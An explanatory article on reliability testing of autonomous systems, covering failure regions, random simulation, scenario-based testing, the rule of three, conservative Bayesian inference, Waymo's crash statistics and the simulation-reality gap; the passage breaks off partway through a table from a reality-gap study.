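# Testing autonomous systems for reliability: random simulation, scenario-based testing and the mapping of failure regions

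## What is a failure region, and how do the three kinds of testing look for it?

An autonomous system is a machine, or a piece of software inside one, that senses its surroundings and acts without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, and software that finds a runway in a camera image so that an aircraft can land itself. Before such a system goes into service, its makers and usually a regulator have to judge how dependable it is. This is hard because a system good enough to deploy may fail so rarely that ordinary testing never reveals a failure.

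Testers can gather evidence in three main ways. They can run the system under randomly drawn conditions and count the failures, pick situations in advance and check each one, or search for the edge between the conditions the system handles and those it does not. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require manufacturers to support their safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These requirements concern where the testing happens, but what a result means depends largely on how testers choose the conditions.

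### Conditions, failures and probabilities

A simple test of a self-driving car might have a pedestrian step out ahead of it, varying only the car's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian appears. Each pair of values is a point x in a two-dimensional space, and each run tests the system at one point. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) treat a runway-detecting neural network the same way, with x consisting of the glide slope angle (how steeply the aircraft descends) and the distance to the runway. A simulator turns each pair into an image, and the network either finds the runway or misses it.

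Most systems need many more than two parameters. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) let x stand for a whole sequence of disturbances, such as everything the pedestrian does from one moment to the next. The space of possible tests then grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers designed the system to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under its definition, a domain can be limited by environment, geography and time of day, and by the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A robotaxi's domain might exclude snow, but its makers would still have to explain what the car does when snow starts to fall.

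The domain defines which conditions count. Testers also need an operational profile, p(x), which is a probability distribution describing how often each condition occurs in real use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating this profile among the open problems for driverless cars, partly because new roads and roadworks keep changing it.

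The failure region F is the set of all conditions in which the system fails. It may be one connected patch or many separate ones. The failure probability is the share of real use that falls inside it:

P(fail) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all x in F.

Both quantities depend on what the testers count as a failure, such as a crash, a near miss or a human taking over. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car reversing at speed spins through 180 degrees. They simulated it at all 1,152 points of a grid of weather, timing and control settings. The car completed the spin to within 10 degrees in 215 runs. When the team also required the car to have stopped rotating and sliding by the end, 195 runs passed. F therefore contains 937 grid points under the first criterion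 and 957 under the second, although the runs are the same.

The figure of 957 out of 1,152, or 83%, is a share of the tested conditions and can't be read as a failure probability without an operational profile. The grid gives fog the same weight as clear weather and puts half the runs at night.

The failure boundary is the surface between F and the conditions in which the system succeeds. On a grid, Chandra Shekar and colleagues take it to be the accepted points that have a rejected neighbour. If the boundary runs parallel to the axes, each parameter acts on its own and testers can vary one at a time. A slanted boundary means that the parameters interact, so testers have to vary them together to find where the system fails.

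A simulator can produce different outcomes from the same traffic settings, as Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) found when they tested driving software in CARLA for *Beyond Infraction Scores*. They therefore estimate the probability of success at each condition and put the boundary where it crosses one half, so the boundary has an error bar.

### Three ways of choosing the runs

In random simulation, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, testers draw conditions from p(x), run the simulator on each and count the failures. If k of N runs fail, k/N estimates P(fail). Zhao and colleagues point out that accumulating miles on real roads is statistically much the same, since the conditions arise in roughly their natural proportions. One advantage is that testers don't need to guess in advance where F lies. However, rare failures take many runs to measure, because N runs without a failure show only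 that P(fail) is below about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Testers can reduce the number of runs with importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting the count with weights. The estimate also depends on simulator fidelity, or how closely simulated outcomes match those of the real system.

Scenario-based testing starts from situations that someone has judged representative, legally required or dangerous. A logical scenario gives ranges of values. For example, a pedestrian steps out 5 to 60 m ahead of a car travelling at 5 to 15 m/s. A concrete scenario fixes every value, say at 21 m and 12.5 m/s. The European rules distinguish nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (rare or difficult conditions) and failure scenarios (a component breaks). As Zhao and colleagues describe it, logical scenarios divide the operational design domain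 into parts, and testers pick a few concrete scenarios from each. Unlike in random simulation, testers use expert knowledge to choose the scenarios, and a good guess about where a system is weak can save many runs. But completing a catalogue of scenarios is not enough to determine the residual risk, which is the probability of failure that remains after testing and repair.

Boundary mapping means choosing test runs to locate the failure boundary, and hence the shape of F. Bulat and colleagues do this along one parameter at a time. In one set of tests, they parked two cars at the sides of a road and narrowed the corridor between them from 3.64 m to nothing in twelve steps. The driving agent TFv6 stopped attempting the passage at a definite width, while another agent, BridgeDrive, attempted it at every width, including when the corridor was fully closed. With several parameters, testers usually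 fit a surrogate model, a statistical model that needs little computation to predict the outcomes of runs not yet made, and use its predictions to choose the next tests.

### What testers may be trying to find out

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. Falsification means finding any x in F. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the x in F with the highest p(x), which is the failure most likely to occur in real use. Failure probability estimation means computing P(fail).

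Moss and colleagues argue that probability estimation covers the other two kinds of testing, since a method that builds up a distribution of failures will have found some and can rank them by likelihood. This holds only if the method finds failures. A tester who sees none in 300 random runs has learned something about P(fail) but has no failure to show an engineer. Falsification, by contrast, often keeps returning to one failure, for example the likeliest or the worst, and so misses the others, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

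Moss and colleagues include the shape of F as a goal beyond the three tasks. They want to characterise all the failure regions so that developers can see where the system is weak.

### Coverage, sample efficiency, interpretability

The kinds of testing can be compared by three standards. One is coverage, which is how much of a space the tests have reached, and it means little unless that space is specified. Dispersion, one of the measures that Corso and colleagues describe, is the radius of the largest ball in the space of conditions that contains no test. It measures how big a failure region could be without any test landing in it.

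The J-turn experiment shows the risk of choosing the wrong space. Chandra Shekar and colleagues use one index to measure the fraction of each parameter's levels that the tests have included, and another to measure the fraction of the failure boundary that the tests have found. No parameter on their grid has more than four levels, so four well-chosen runs out of 1,152 would bring the first index to 100% while finding at most four points of the boundary. The second index is much more informative, but calculating it requires knowing the whole boundary, so the team had to run the entire grid once. Outside an experiment, testers would not normally know the boundary in advance.

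Sample efficiency is how much testers learn per run. It matters most when the simulator is slow or the test uses a real vehicle. It also depends on the aim, since a run that helps locate a boundary may add very little to an estimate of P(fail).

Interpretability is what a person can learn from the result. The Stanford thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* states that black-box sampling produces examples of failures but no high-level description of them. An engineer can replay an example, but to warn an operator or restrict a system's use, the engineer needs a statement such as "it fails when the speed is in this range and the distance is in that one".

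### Blocks, strips and points

Whether such a statement exists depends on the shape of F, and software testers studied that question long before driverless cars. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, review the work, including a classification by Chan and colleagues into block, strip and point patterns. Their examples are programs with two whole-number inputs, X and Y:

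- Block: the program should output 2X whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10, but a programmer wrote X. Every input in that square fails.
- Strip: a condition should read "Y at most 1" and instead reads "Y at most 0". The program goes wrong only where Y equals 1, along a thin line that crosses the whole space.
- Point: the program subtracts where it should add, but only when X and Y are both multiples of 4. About one pair in sixteen fails, and no two failing pairs are neighbours.

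The categories are loose. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) classifies a circular region as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip.

Several groups have found that failures cluster. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* gives experimental and theoretical evidence for contiguous failure regions, which he calls "blob" defects. Chen and colleagues cite similar findings by Ammann and Knight for missile control programs, by Finelli, and by van der Meulen and colleagues for a large collection of programs by different authors. White and Cohen explain how a mistake in a program's branching condition produces such a region. The mistake shifts the boundary between two cases, so every input between the correct boundary and the wrong one fails. Chan and colleagues hold that failure regions shaped like blocks and strips are more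 common than points.

Adaptive random testing provides indirect support as well. It places each new test far from earlier tests that passed, which makes sense only if the neighbours of a passing input tend to pass too. In experiments on twelve published numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, it needed up to 50% fewer tests than plain random testing to reach the first failure.

There is some reason to expect failures to cluster in driverless cars too, because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed, and a car that hits the pedestrian at 13 m/s will often do so at 13.1 m/s. But the older evidence comes mostly from conventional programs, not from neural networks that read camera images. Ammann and Knight also limited their finding to the resolution at which they scanned, and a scan cannot reveal gaps finer than its own spacing. Clustering looks like a sensible working assumption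 for autonomous systems, but testers should check it in each case. Boundary mapping depends heavily on this assumption, since a surrogate model predicts the outcome in an untested condition from the results in tested conditions nearby.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

In the pedestrian example, the car's speed varies between 5 and 15 m/s and the pedestrian's distance between 5 and 60 m, with every combination equally likely. System A fails in one rectangle, say at 12 to 13 m/s when the pedestrian appears 20 to 22 m ahead. This rectangle covers (1 × 2) / (10 × 55), or 0.36%, of the space, which is also P(fail) because all combinations are equally likely. System B fails at tiny spots all over the space, and their areas add up to the same 0.36%.

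The chance that n random runs miss every failure is (1 − 0.0036364)^n. For 300 runs this is 0.335, so about one tester in three would see no failures. A tester needs about 823 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. These figures are the same for A and B, because the chance that a random run fails depends only on the total size of F.

Other ways of choosing the runs treat the two systems differently. A regular grid of 280 runs, with 10 speeds and 28 distances, cannot miss A's rectangle, because neighbouring grid points are at most 1 m/s and 2 m apart. On B, the same grid has roughly a 64% chance of hitting a failure, no better than 280 random runs. The guarantee for A assumes that somebody knew the rectangle's minimum size beforehand, which in practice nobody does. A catalogue of fifteen evenly spaced concrete scenarios would have about a 6% chance of catching A's fault, unless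 an engineer had reason to suspect that corner.

Once a tester has found one failure, they can quickly tell the systems apart by trying similar runs. Most small changes to the speed or distance in a failing run of A produce another failure, while nearly all the runs close to a failing run of B pass. A few dozen further runs will trace the sides of A's rectangle. Random simulation would eventually hint at this difference too, because 823 runs produce about three failures on average, and A's would all lie close together.

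The car controls its speed but not where a pedestrian appears. If engineers stop A from cruising between 12 and 13 m/s, they remove a tenth of its speed range and all of its failures. A tenth of B's failures lie in that band, but the same ban would leave B's failure probability at 0.36%, because B fails just as often at the speeds it would use instead.

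## How low a failure rate can failure-free running demonstrate?

A count of failures in random runs reflects only the total size of the failure region, and even that is hard to measure when a system rarely fails. Most of its test records contain no failures, so testers have to infer from successes alone how small the failure probability must be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on every run, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen n successes can look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have been a one-in-twenty fluke:

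(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any larger p would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time, so testers report, with 95% confidence, that p is below 3/n.

In the pedestrian example, 300 clean runs show that the failure rate p is below 1%; its true value is 0.36%. Showing that p is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires about ten times as many runs.

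Here, "95% confidence" describes how demanding the test was. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that chance depends on how likely the various values of p were before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people use both to make decisions. The rule assumes that the system does not change during the test and that the runs follow the operational profile.

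Requiring a failure-free record is also hard on the manufacturer, because it can reject a system that is better than required. A system that fails half as often as the claim allows will fail 1.5 times on average over 3/p runs, so it has only a 22% chance of completing them without a failure. Even a system that fails a tenth as often as allowed has about a one in four chance of failing at least once.

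### What a failure costs

When one run has failed, testers calculate the probability of at most one failure in n runs, which is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). With m = np, this is approximately e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5% at m = 4.74. Testers therefore need 4.74/p runs instead of 3/p. The table continues the calculation and applies it to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate used later in this section, counting each mile as a run.

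| Failures seen | Total runs needed | At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.74/p | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 6.30/p | 578 million miles |
| 3 | 7.75/p | 711 million miles |
| 10 | 16.96/p | 1.56 billion miles |

*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) derives the same kind of formula using Bayesian inference. It represents belief about the failure rate as a gamma distribution with two parameters. Each failure adds one to the first, and each unit of testing adds one to the second. If every rate is equally plausible before testing, the formula reproduces the table.

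The table applies only if nobody changes the system. Engineers who find a fault will normally repair it, and strictly speaking the repaired system is a new one with no test runs yet. They probably have good reason to think it is better than the old one, but the rule of three doesn't account for that reason.

### Measuring the rate takes far longer

Often testers want an estimate of the failure probability as well as a ceiling on it. In n independent runs the number of failures k has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the estimate k/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

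relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the testers collect. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 100/p runs. For systems A and B this is 27,500 runs, against the 823 that give a 95% chance of seeing any failure at all. For a system that fails once in a million runs it is 100 million, which would take one computer about 32 years if each simulated run lasted ten seconds. To have a 95% chance of landing within 10% of the true value, testers need about 384 failures. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed, sometimes greatly, but testers on real roads can't choose to meet dangerous conditions more often.

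### From airliners to driverless cars

Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, made this arithmetic famous among safety engineers. Civil aviation aims to keep catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems below about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from failure-free running alone would take three billion hours, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Zhao and colleagues summarise the conclusion that some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence in them. Such a requirement is usually called "ultra-high reliability".

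Littlewood and Strigini also put the limit in Bayesian terms. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing. A year without failure is therefore decent evidence about the following year but very poor evidence about the next thousand years.

Kalra and Paddock carried out the corresponding calculation for driverless cars in 2016, at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate for American drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of a death, and assumed that the car does not change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin complains that their study reaches the same conclusion as the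 two 1993 papers and cites neither.

The answer depends heavily on what the company wants to show:

- To show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, with no deaths along the way, it needs 275 million miles.
- To show that they are safer, when they are in fact 20% safer, it needs about 5 billion. The gap between 1.09 and 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles is small, and random variation hides it until about 43 people have died.
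- With 5 billion miles, such a company still has only an even chance of passing the test, because half the time its cars will have had slightly worse luck than average. For an 80% chance it needs about 11 billion.

People usually quote the first figure, 275 million miles, which is by far the easiest to reach. Reaching it without a death would also take luck, because cars 20% safer than human drivers would have about a 9% chance of doing so.

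### What prior knowledge can save

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its makers have simulated it, checked its parts and built in backup systems. It seems wasteful for an assessor to ignore this evidence, and Bayesian inference offers a way to include it. To represent this evidence, the assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The assessor then uses the test results to shift weight towards the rates that make those results most likely, which gives the posterior distribution.

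With few or no failures, the exact shape of the prior can determine the conclusion about the failure rate. An assessor might be able to justify being 90% sure that the rate is below a given value, but could hardly justify a complete probability distribution. Choosing a distribution for mathematical convenience adds beliefs that no evidence supports.

Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to get round this. It has four steps:

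1. The assessor states only what the evidence supports. In their example there is a probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, which is a hundred times better than human drivers. The rate also can't be lower than 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or an engine can always fail catastrophically.
2. Infinitely many priors fit those two statements. The assessor looks for the one that gives the least confidence in the claim, which here is that the death rate is at most p, the human rate.
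3. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior consists of just two points. After a clean record, one point has probability θ and lies at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The other has probability 1 − θ and lies just above p, where the car violates the claim by the smallest possible margin and so has the best chance of having stayed lucky.
4. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence in the claim after n clean miles:

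θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε). Zhao and colleagues report the results for θ = 10% and θ = 90%, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
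| 95% | none |

An assessor who gives the goal even odds needs almost exactly as much driving as Kalra and Paddock calculated. Strong prior confidence cuts that to a quarter, and an assessor who starts at 95% confidence accepts the claim before any driving. The result is coherent, but at the bottom of the table nearly all the evidence comes from sources other than road driving.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prior as strong as 90% could rest on a separate safety subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. It would help to know how many similar subsystems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of faults. The robotaxi company Waymo describes a similar safeguard in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an independent onboard layer that checks every path the driving software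 proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. But that layer is itself AI-based, so it is harder to verify than the simple subsystem Zhao and colleagues have in mind and would support a weaker prior.

No amount of clean driving will support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor expressed no belief about any lower failure rate. Claims only slightly looser than ε require very many clean miles, because p − ε is in the denominator. When the standard is less extreme, prior knowledge can reduce the required driving to a practical distance. For a farm vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 830 clean miles, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

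A single death reverses the advantage. In the worst prior, the "good" point then moves from ε down to the assessor's floor of 10⁻¹⁵, because a car that good would almost never kill anyone, and a death therefore counts heavily against the belief that the car was good. With 90% prior confidence, the requirement for matching human drivers rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, while the classical figure rises only from 275 million to 435 million. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the requirement would be about 920 million miles, so the choice of floor, which nobody can measure, can change the requirement by hundreds of millions of miles. Assessors who want to rely on a strong prior should probably say in advance how they chose that floor.

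### When the record omits the kind of failure

A worst-case calculation is only as conservative as the data allow, so it may not make up for missing detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor inside a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, but many logs record only that it failed.

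Salako and Muhammad find that, when no failures have been recorded, the required number of clean decisions is the same whether or not the log distinguishes the two types of failure. After a single failure, however, an assessor who doesn't know its type can regain the lost confidence with a moderate number of further successes. An assessor who does know the type, and whose prior sets a minimum probability for each type separately, may need about a thousand times as many (around 10¹³, after an initial clean run of 9 × 10¹¹). If that assessor's prior sets a minimum only for the two types combined, confidence falls to zero and no amount of clean running restores it.

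That last result is surprising, but it follows from what the prior leaves open. A prior that limits only the total allows for a good monitor that never raises false alarms and makes only the other mistake. The worst-case prior places all its probability of a good monitor on that case. One false alarm rules the case out, so only the bad monitor remains possible. If the log doesn't record error types, the assessor can't tell that this has happened and gets an optimistic answer from a procedure designed to be pessimistic. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every combination of error types consistent with the log and keep the lowest confidence.

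They also examine the assumption that runs are independent, which everything so far has relied on. A car that spends a week in light traffic and sunshine will produce a long series of successes, but these are little evidence of how it will perform the following week. If the assessor allows for some doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence first rises with failure-free running, then falls towards zero, because an extremely long run without failures starts to seem more likely to reflect easy conditions than a good monitor.

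### The driving record in 2026

For a long time, people used the mileage figures mostly to argue for methods other than driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, an October 2023 presentation to San Francisco's county transportation authority, Koopman (2023) estimated that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles. Each company had then driven about 5 million miles in the city. As recently as December 2025, Ladkin defended the RAND study against Koopman's remark that it was dated. He upheld both its calculations and its conclusion that driving alone could not demonstrate safety now or in the reasonably near future.

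The calculations have held up better than the conclusion. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company. They drove about 220 million of those miles in the previous eighteen months.

At Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, 200 million miles without a death would give 89% confidence (1 − e^(−2.18)) that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. The June total would give 94.8%, and another 3.5 million miles, which the fleet presumably drove in July, would bring it to 95%. The easiest of the RAND targets is therefore within reach, provided nobody died.

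Waymo publishes deaths and serious injuries as a single category. It reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The number of fatal crashes among the classified cases is therefore between zero and three, and the conclusion depends on both that number and the benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counts how often human drivers were involved in fatal crashes in the cities where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. Its totals give about 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, twice the RAND figure, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver.

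| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Confidence at 1.09 per 100 million miles | Confidence at 2.2 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 79% | 98% |
| 2 | 57% | 94% |
| 3 | 34% | 85% |

The second benchmark is fairer to Waymo because it covers similar streets and counts the same kind of event. Against this benchmark, the record already favours Waymo's cars fairly strongly unless all three crashes were fatal. But one or two events could change that conclusion substantially, and events can be hard to classify. According to police, a car in Dallas struck a man in August 2026 and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so such a death could count against its cars even if no human or automated driver could have prevented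 it.

Less severe crashes are much easier to measure. Only three serious crashes occurred, but even the upper 95% limit on that count, 7.75, is just 13% of the expected 58. The evidence for ordinary crashes is stronger still and comes from outside the company.

Teoh and colleagues began with the reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with American regulators, covering July 2021 to December 2024. After merging duplicates they had 977 incidents, many of them trivial, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. They removed incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or involved a human at the wheel. They then read the description of each remaining crash and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers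 in the same places and years had 4.06 per million miles.

The ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The Monte Carlo formula explains the width of that interval. The human rate is based on some 900,000 crashes and adds almost no uncertainty, but Waymo's 64 crashes give a relative error of 1/√64, or 12.5%. Twice that error on either side of 0.32 gives roughly the published range. The estimates quickly become less precise when the crashes are split by type. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, and the interval for that ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could be much safer around cyclists than human drivers are, or much more dangerous. At the human rate, only 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over the same 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none was uninformative.

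### Koopman's objections

Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University maintains that Waymo's safety claims are overstated and that it will be years before anyone knows the statistics at scale. *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, a 2025 Center for Auto Safety podcast episode, put the shortfall at about a billion miles of data. That is a reasonable amount to ask for on the RAND benchmark. Human drivers would cause about eleven deaths over a billion miles, and a company could still show parity with them after five, so the result would no longer depend on a single accident.

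He also objected in 2026 that the human baselines are weak, particularly those that include the pandemic years, when traffic was unusual. Teoh and colleagues checked this for 2021 and found that leaving the year out made no important difference. Comparing their figures with Waymo's answers the objection better. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 3.77 per million miles, after correcting for unreported crashes and giving more weight to the streets its cars use most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and arrive at 1.49. Although these baselines differ by a factor of two and a half, the reduction in injury crashes is 82% by Waymo's method and 81% by theirs, because each method defines crashes about as broadly for the cars as for human drivers. The periods and cities are not identical, and both analyses depend on mileage that Waymo reports itself. Even so, a poor baseline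 is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

It also matters which drivers the cars are compared with. An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is a lower standard than careful drivers alone would set, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe".

Koopman's point about empty cars is stronger. A robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in the institute's sample were empty. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the injury figures look better, although they add that exposing fewer people to crashes may be a real benefit to the public. Empty cars explain much less of the 68% reduction in crashes of all severities, because a car can crash with nobody in it.

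Crash rates leave out some harms, such as robotaxis blocking fire trucks, which *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* mentions. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman criticise the industry for treating fewer collisions as the only safety measure that matters. Driving more miles does not solve this problem, because it concerns what counts as a failure. If testers leave blocked fire trucks out of the failure region, they will get a precise estimate of a failure rate that excludes those incidents.

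Teoh and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate, or to other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, likewise called the cars safer "on a limited scale". Austin was the only city in the study where Waymo did not beat the human crash rate. Its rate was 3% higher, but that figure was based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.25. The early Austin figure turned out to be mostly noise, which shows that it can take a long time to establish how safe the cars are in a new city.

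The most serious objection is that the software keeps changing. Several versions drove the 271 million miles, and the current one may have covered only a small part of them. Teoh and colleagues point to the consistency of the results over the years, with studies in 2017 and 2024 finding crash rates 64% and 55% lower than those of human drivers. This consistency is good evidence about the company's development practices, but somewhat weaker evidence about how safe its next release will be.

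Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's driving record an assessor can count toward a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim given a 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The same calculation applies to a move from one city to another. At the fleet's average pace since the start of 2025, 19 million miles takes about seven weeks and 170 million about fourteen months. A company that updates its cars more often than that cannot rely on road miles alone to show that each version is as safe as the last, and needs evidence it can collect again for every release. Simulation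 is the obvious candidate, and Waymo has already simulated tens of billions of miles.

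## What does a simulated failure rate say about the real system?

Simulation can provide enough miles to estimate how often a simulated car fails in a simulated world. At the RAND benchmark for human drivers, ten billion simulated miles would contain about 109 deaths, enough for a relative error of about 10%, and a company can repeat the runs for every release. The simulated rate matches the real one only if each condition comes up about as often in the simulator as on real roads, and if the simulated car fails about as often in each condition as the real one would.

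### Three sources of error

Suppose testers draw conditions from a profile q(x), their best guess at the true operational profile p(x). In condition x the system fails with probability s(x) in the simulator and r(x) in reality. These are probabilities because two runs with the same settings can end differently. If k of N simulated runs fail, the gap between k/N and the real failure probability has three parts:

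k/N − P(fail) = [k/N − ∫ s(x) q(x) dx] + ∫ s(x) [q(x) − p(x)] dx + ∫ [s(x) − r(x)] p(x) dx

- Sampling error is the difference between k/N and the simulator's own long-run failure rate.
- Profile error comes from drawing some conditions too often or too rarely. It matters most for dangerous conditions, because s(x) multiplies the mistake.
- Outcome error comes from a simulator in which the system fails where the real one would succeed, or succeeds where the real one would fail.

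Increasing the number of runs, N, reduces only the sampling error. A hundred times as many runs cuts that error to a tenth but leaves the other two errors unchanged. The confidence interval that testers usually publish covers only sampling error, so after billions of runs it can be extremely narrow and still exclude the true failure rate.

### A rare condition, miscounted

Zhao and colleagues write the overall failure probability as the sum of the failure rates in each kind of condition, each weighted by that condition's share of real use. If a share is wrong, that condition's failure rate gets too much or too little weight in the total.

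Suppose a car fails once in a million runs in ordinary conditions, but once in ten when low sun reflecting off a wet road nearly blinds its cameras. Using traffic data logged in summer, the testers estimated that this glare occurs in 0.001% of runs. Over a whole year, it occurs in 0.01%.

| | Testers' profile | True profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with glare | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Failures per million runs, ordinary conditions | 1 | 1 |
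| Failures per million runs, glare | 1 | 10 |
| Failures per million runs, total | 2 | 11 |

A billion simulated runs will produce about 2,000 failures, and the testers will report 2.00 failures per million runs, with a 95% interval from 1.91 to 2.09. The true rate is 11 per million, 5.5 times the estimate. Ten billion runs would narrow the interval to between 1.97 and 2.03 but bring the estimate no closer to the true rate. The simulator in this example is perfect, and the error arises because the testers misjudged the conditions of fewer than one run in 10,000.

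This kind of error is easy to correct once somebody notices it. If the testers kept separate results for glare, they can recalculate the total failure rate for any share of glare without running more simulations. They can also measure the real share without waiting for the car to fail. A million real encounters would include about 100 with glare, which is enough to estimate its share with a relative error of 10%. Estimating the failure rate itself that precisely on real roads would take about nine million encounters and 100 failures. A condition that nobody thought to put in the simulator is harder to correct for, because no number of simulated runs will include it.

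### The same course, simulated and real

Outcome error is harder to measure because it requires running the same test both in the simulator and with a real machine. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small-scale car on indoor tracks and a digital copy of both. They tested an end-to-end neural network, which turns camera images directly into steering and speed, and a modular system, which has separate software for detecting obstacles by lidar (laser ranging), planning a path and following it.

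On an easy course, with obstacles on straight stretches, both systems completed every run in simulation and in reality. The team then put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and later moved the car to an unfamiliar room. They counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles at the bend | 4 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
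| End-to-end, obstacles at the bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

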